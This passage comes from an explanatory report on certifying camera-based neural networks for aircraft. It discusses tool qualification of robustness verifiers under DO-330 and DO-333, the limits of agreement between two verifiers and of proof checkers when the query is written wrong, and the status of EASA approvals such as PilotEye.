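A verifier doesn't produce flight software, so it can't insert an error, but it can miss one by reporting a fragile network as robust. If the applicant uses the proofs to reduce testing of a level A landing system, the verifier needs tool qualification level 4 (TQL-4). TQL-5 is enough if the proofs only automate one check and all other tests remain.

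TQL-5 mainly requires a clear description of what the tool must do and evidence that it does this in the applicant's setting. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed. This would be hard to produce for research verifiers, which change every year and depend on large software libraries that other groups maintain. The verifiers also still contain bugs, as the wrong answers in the 2026 competition show.

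The applicant can avoid qualifying the verifier if something else checks its answers. EASA writes in its 2026 paper that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". DO-330 applies the same principle to ordinary tools. An engineer can easily check a counterexample by running the network on the image and looking at the output. For a claimed proof, the applicant needs either a qualified verifier or a proof file that a small, qualified program checks.

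Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence. VeriNet and α,β-CROWN reached the same totals on the bias-field benchmark, which makes a simple programming error less likely. But two tools can share a faulty library or read the same faulty query. If an engineer forgets to include clipping in the query, both tools can correctly prove robustness over a set that lacks overexposed images.

A proof checker would not detect this mistake either, because the proof is valid for the query as written. Someone who didn't write the query therefore has to check that it matches the requirement. One way is to generate images from the query at several settings and compare them with images that a separate program has brightened or darkened. The program that builds the query may also need qualification, since a mistake there could hide a failure in the network.

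DO-333, a 2011 supplement to aviation's main software standard, already permits applicants to replace some tests of ordinary software with formal proofs if they justify the soundness of the method. However, it doesn't supply the property to prove. Engineers can derive that property from a written requirement for a braking program, but for a vision network they first have to decide which changes in the image represent changes in the light outside.

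### Has a regulator approved a camera-based network?

As of autumn 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a camera-based neural network for a safety-critical aircraft function. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals within 12 months, beginning with a system that warns crews when they may overrun the runway, followed by traffic detection. Overrun warning systems usually work from position, speed and runway data rather than camera images.

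According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, indicated that a traffic-detection system could be certified early in 2026. EASA would continue to have the system's safety assessed in service. The description fits PilotEye.

Little is public about the evidence for PilotEye beyond the regulators' audits, and nothing published indicates that the evidence includes robustness proofs. Approval would show that regulators can accept a camera-based network, but it would be a limited precedent for automatic landing. A pilot who uses PilotEye still has to look for other aircraft, and so may see one that the system misses. During an automatic landing in poor visibility, the crew may have no outside view to check the calculated position against.
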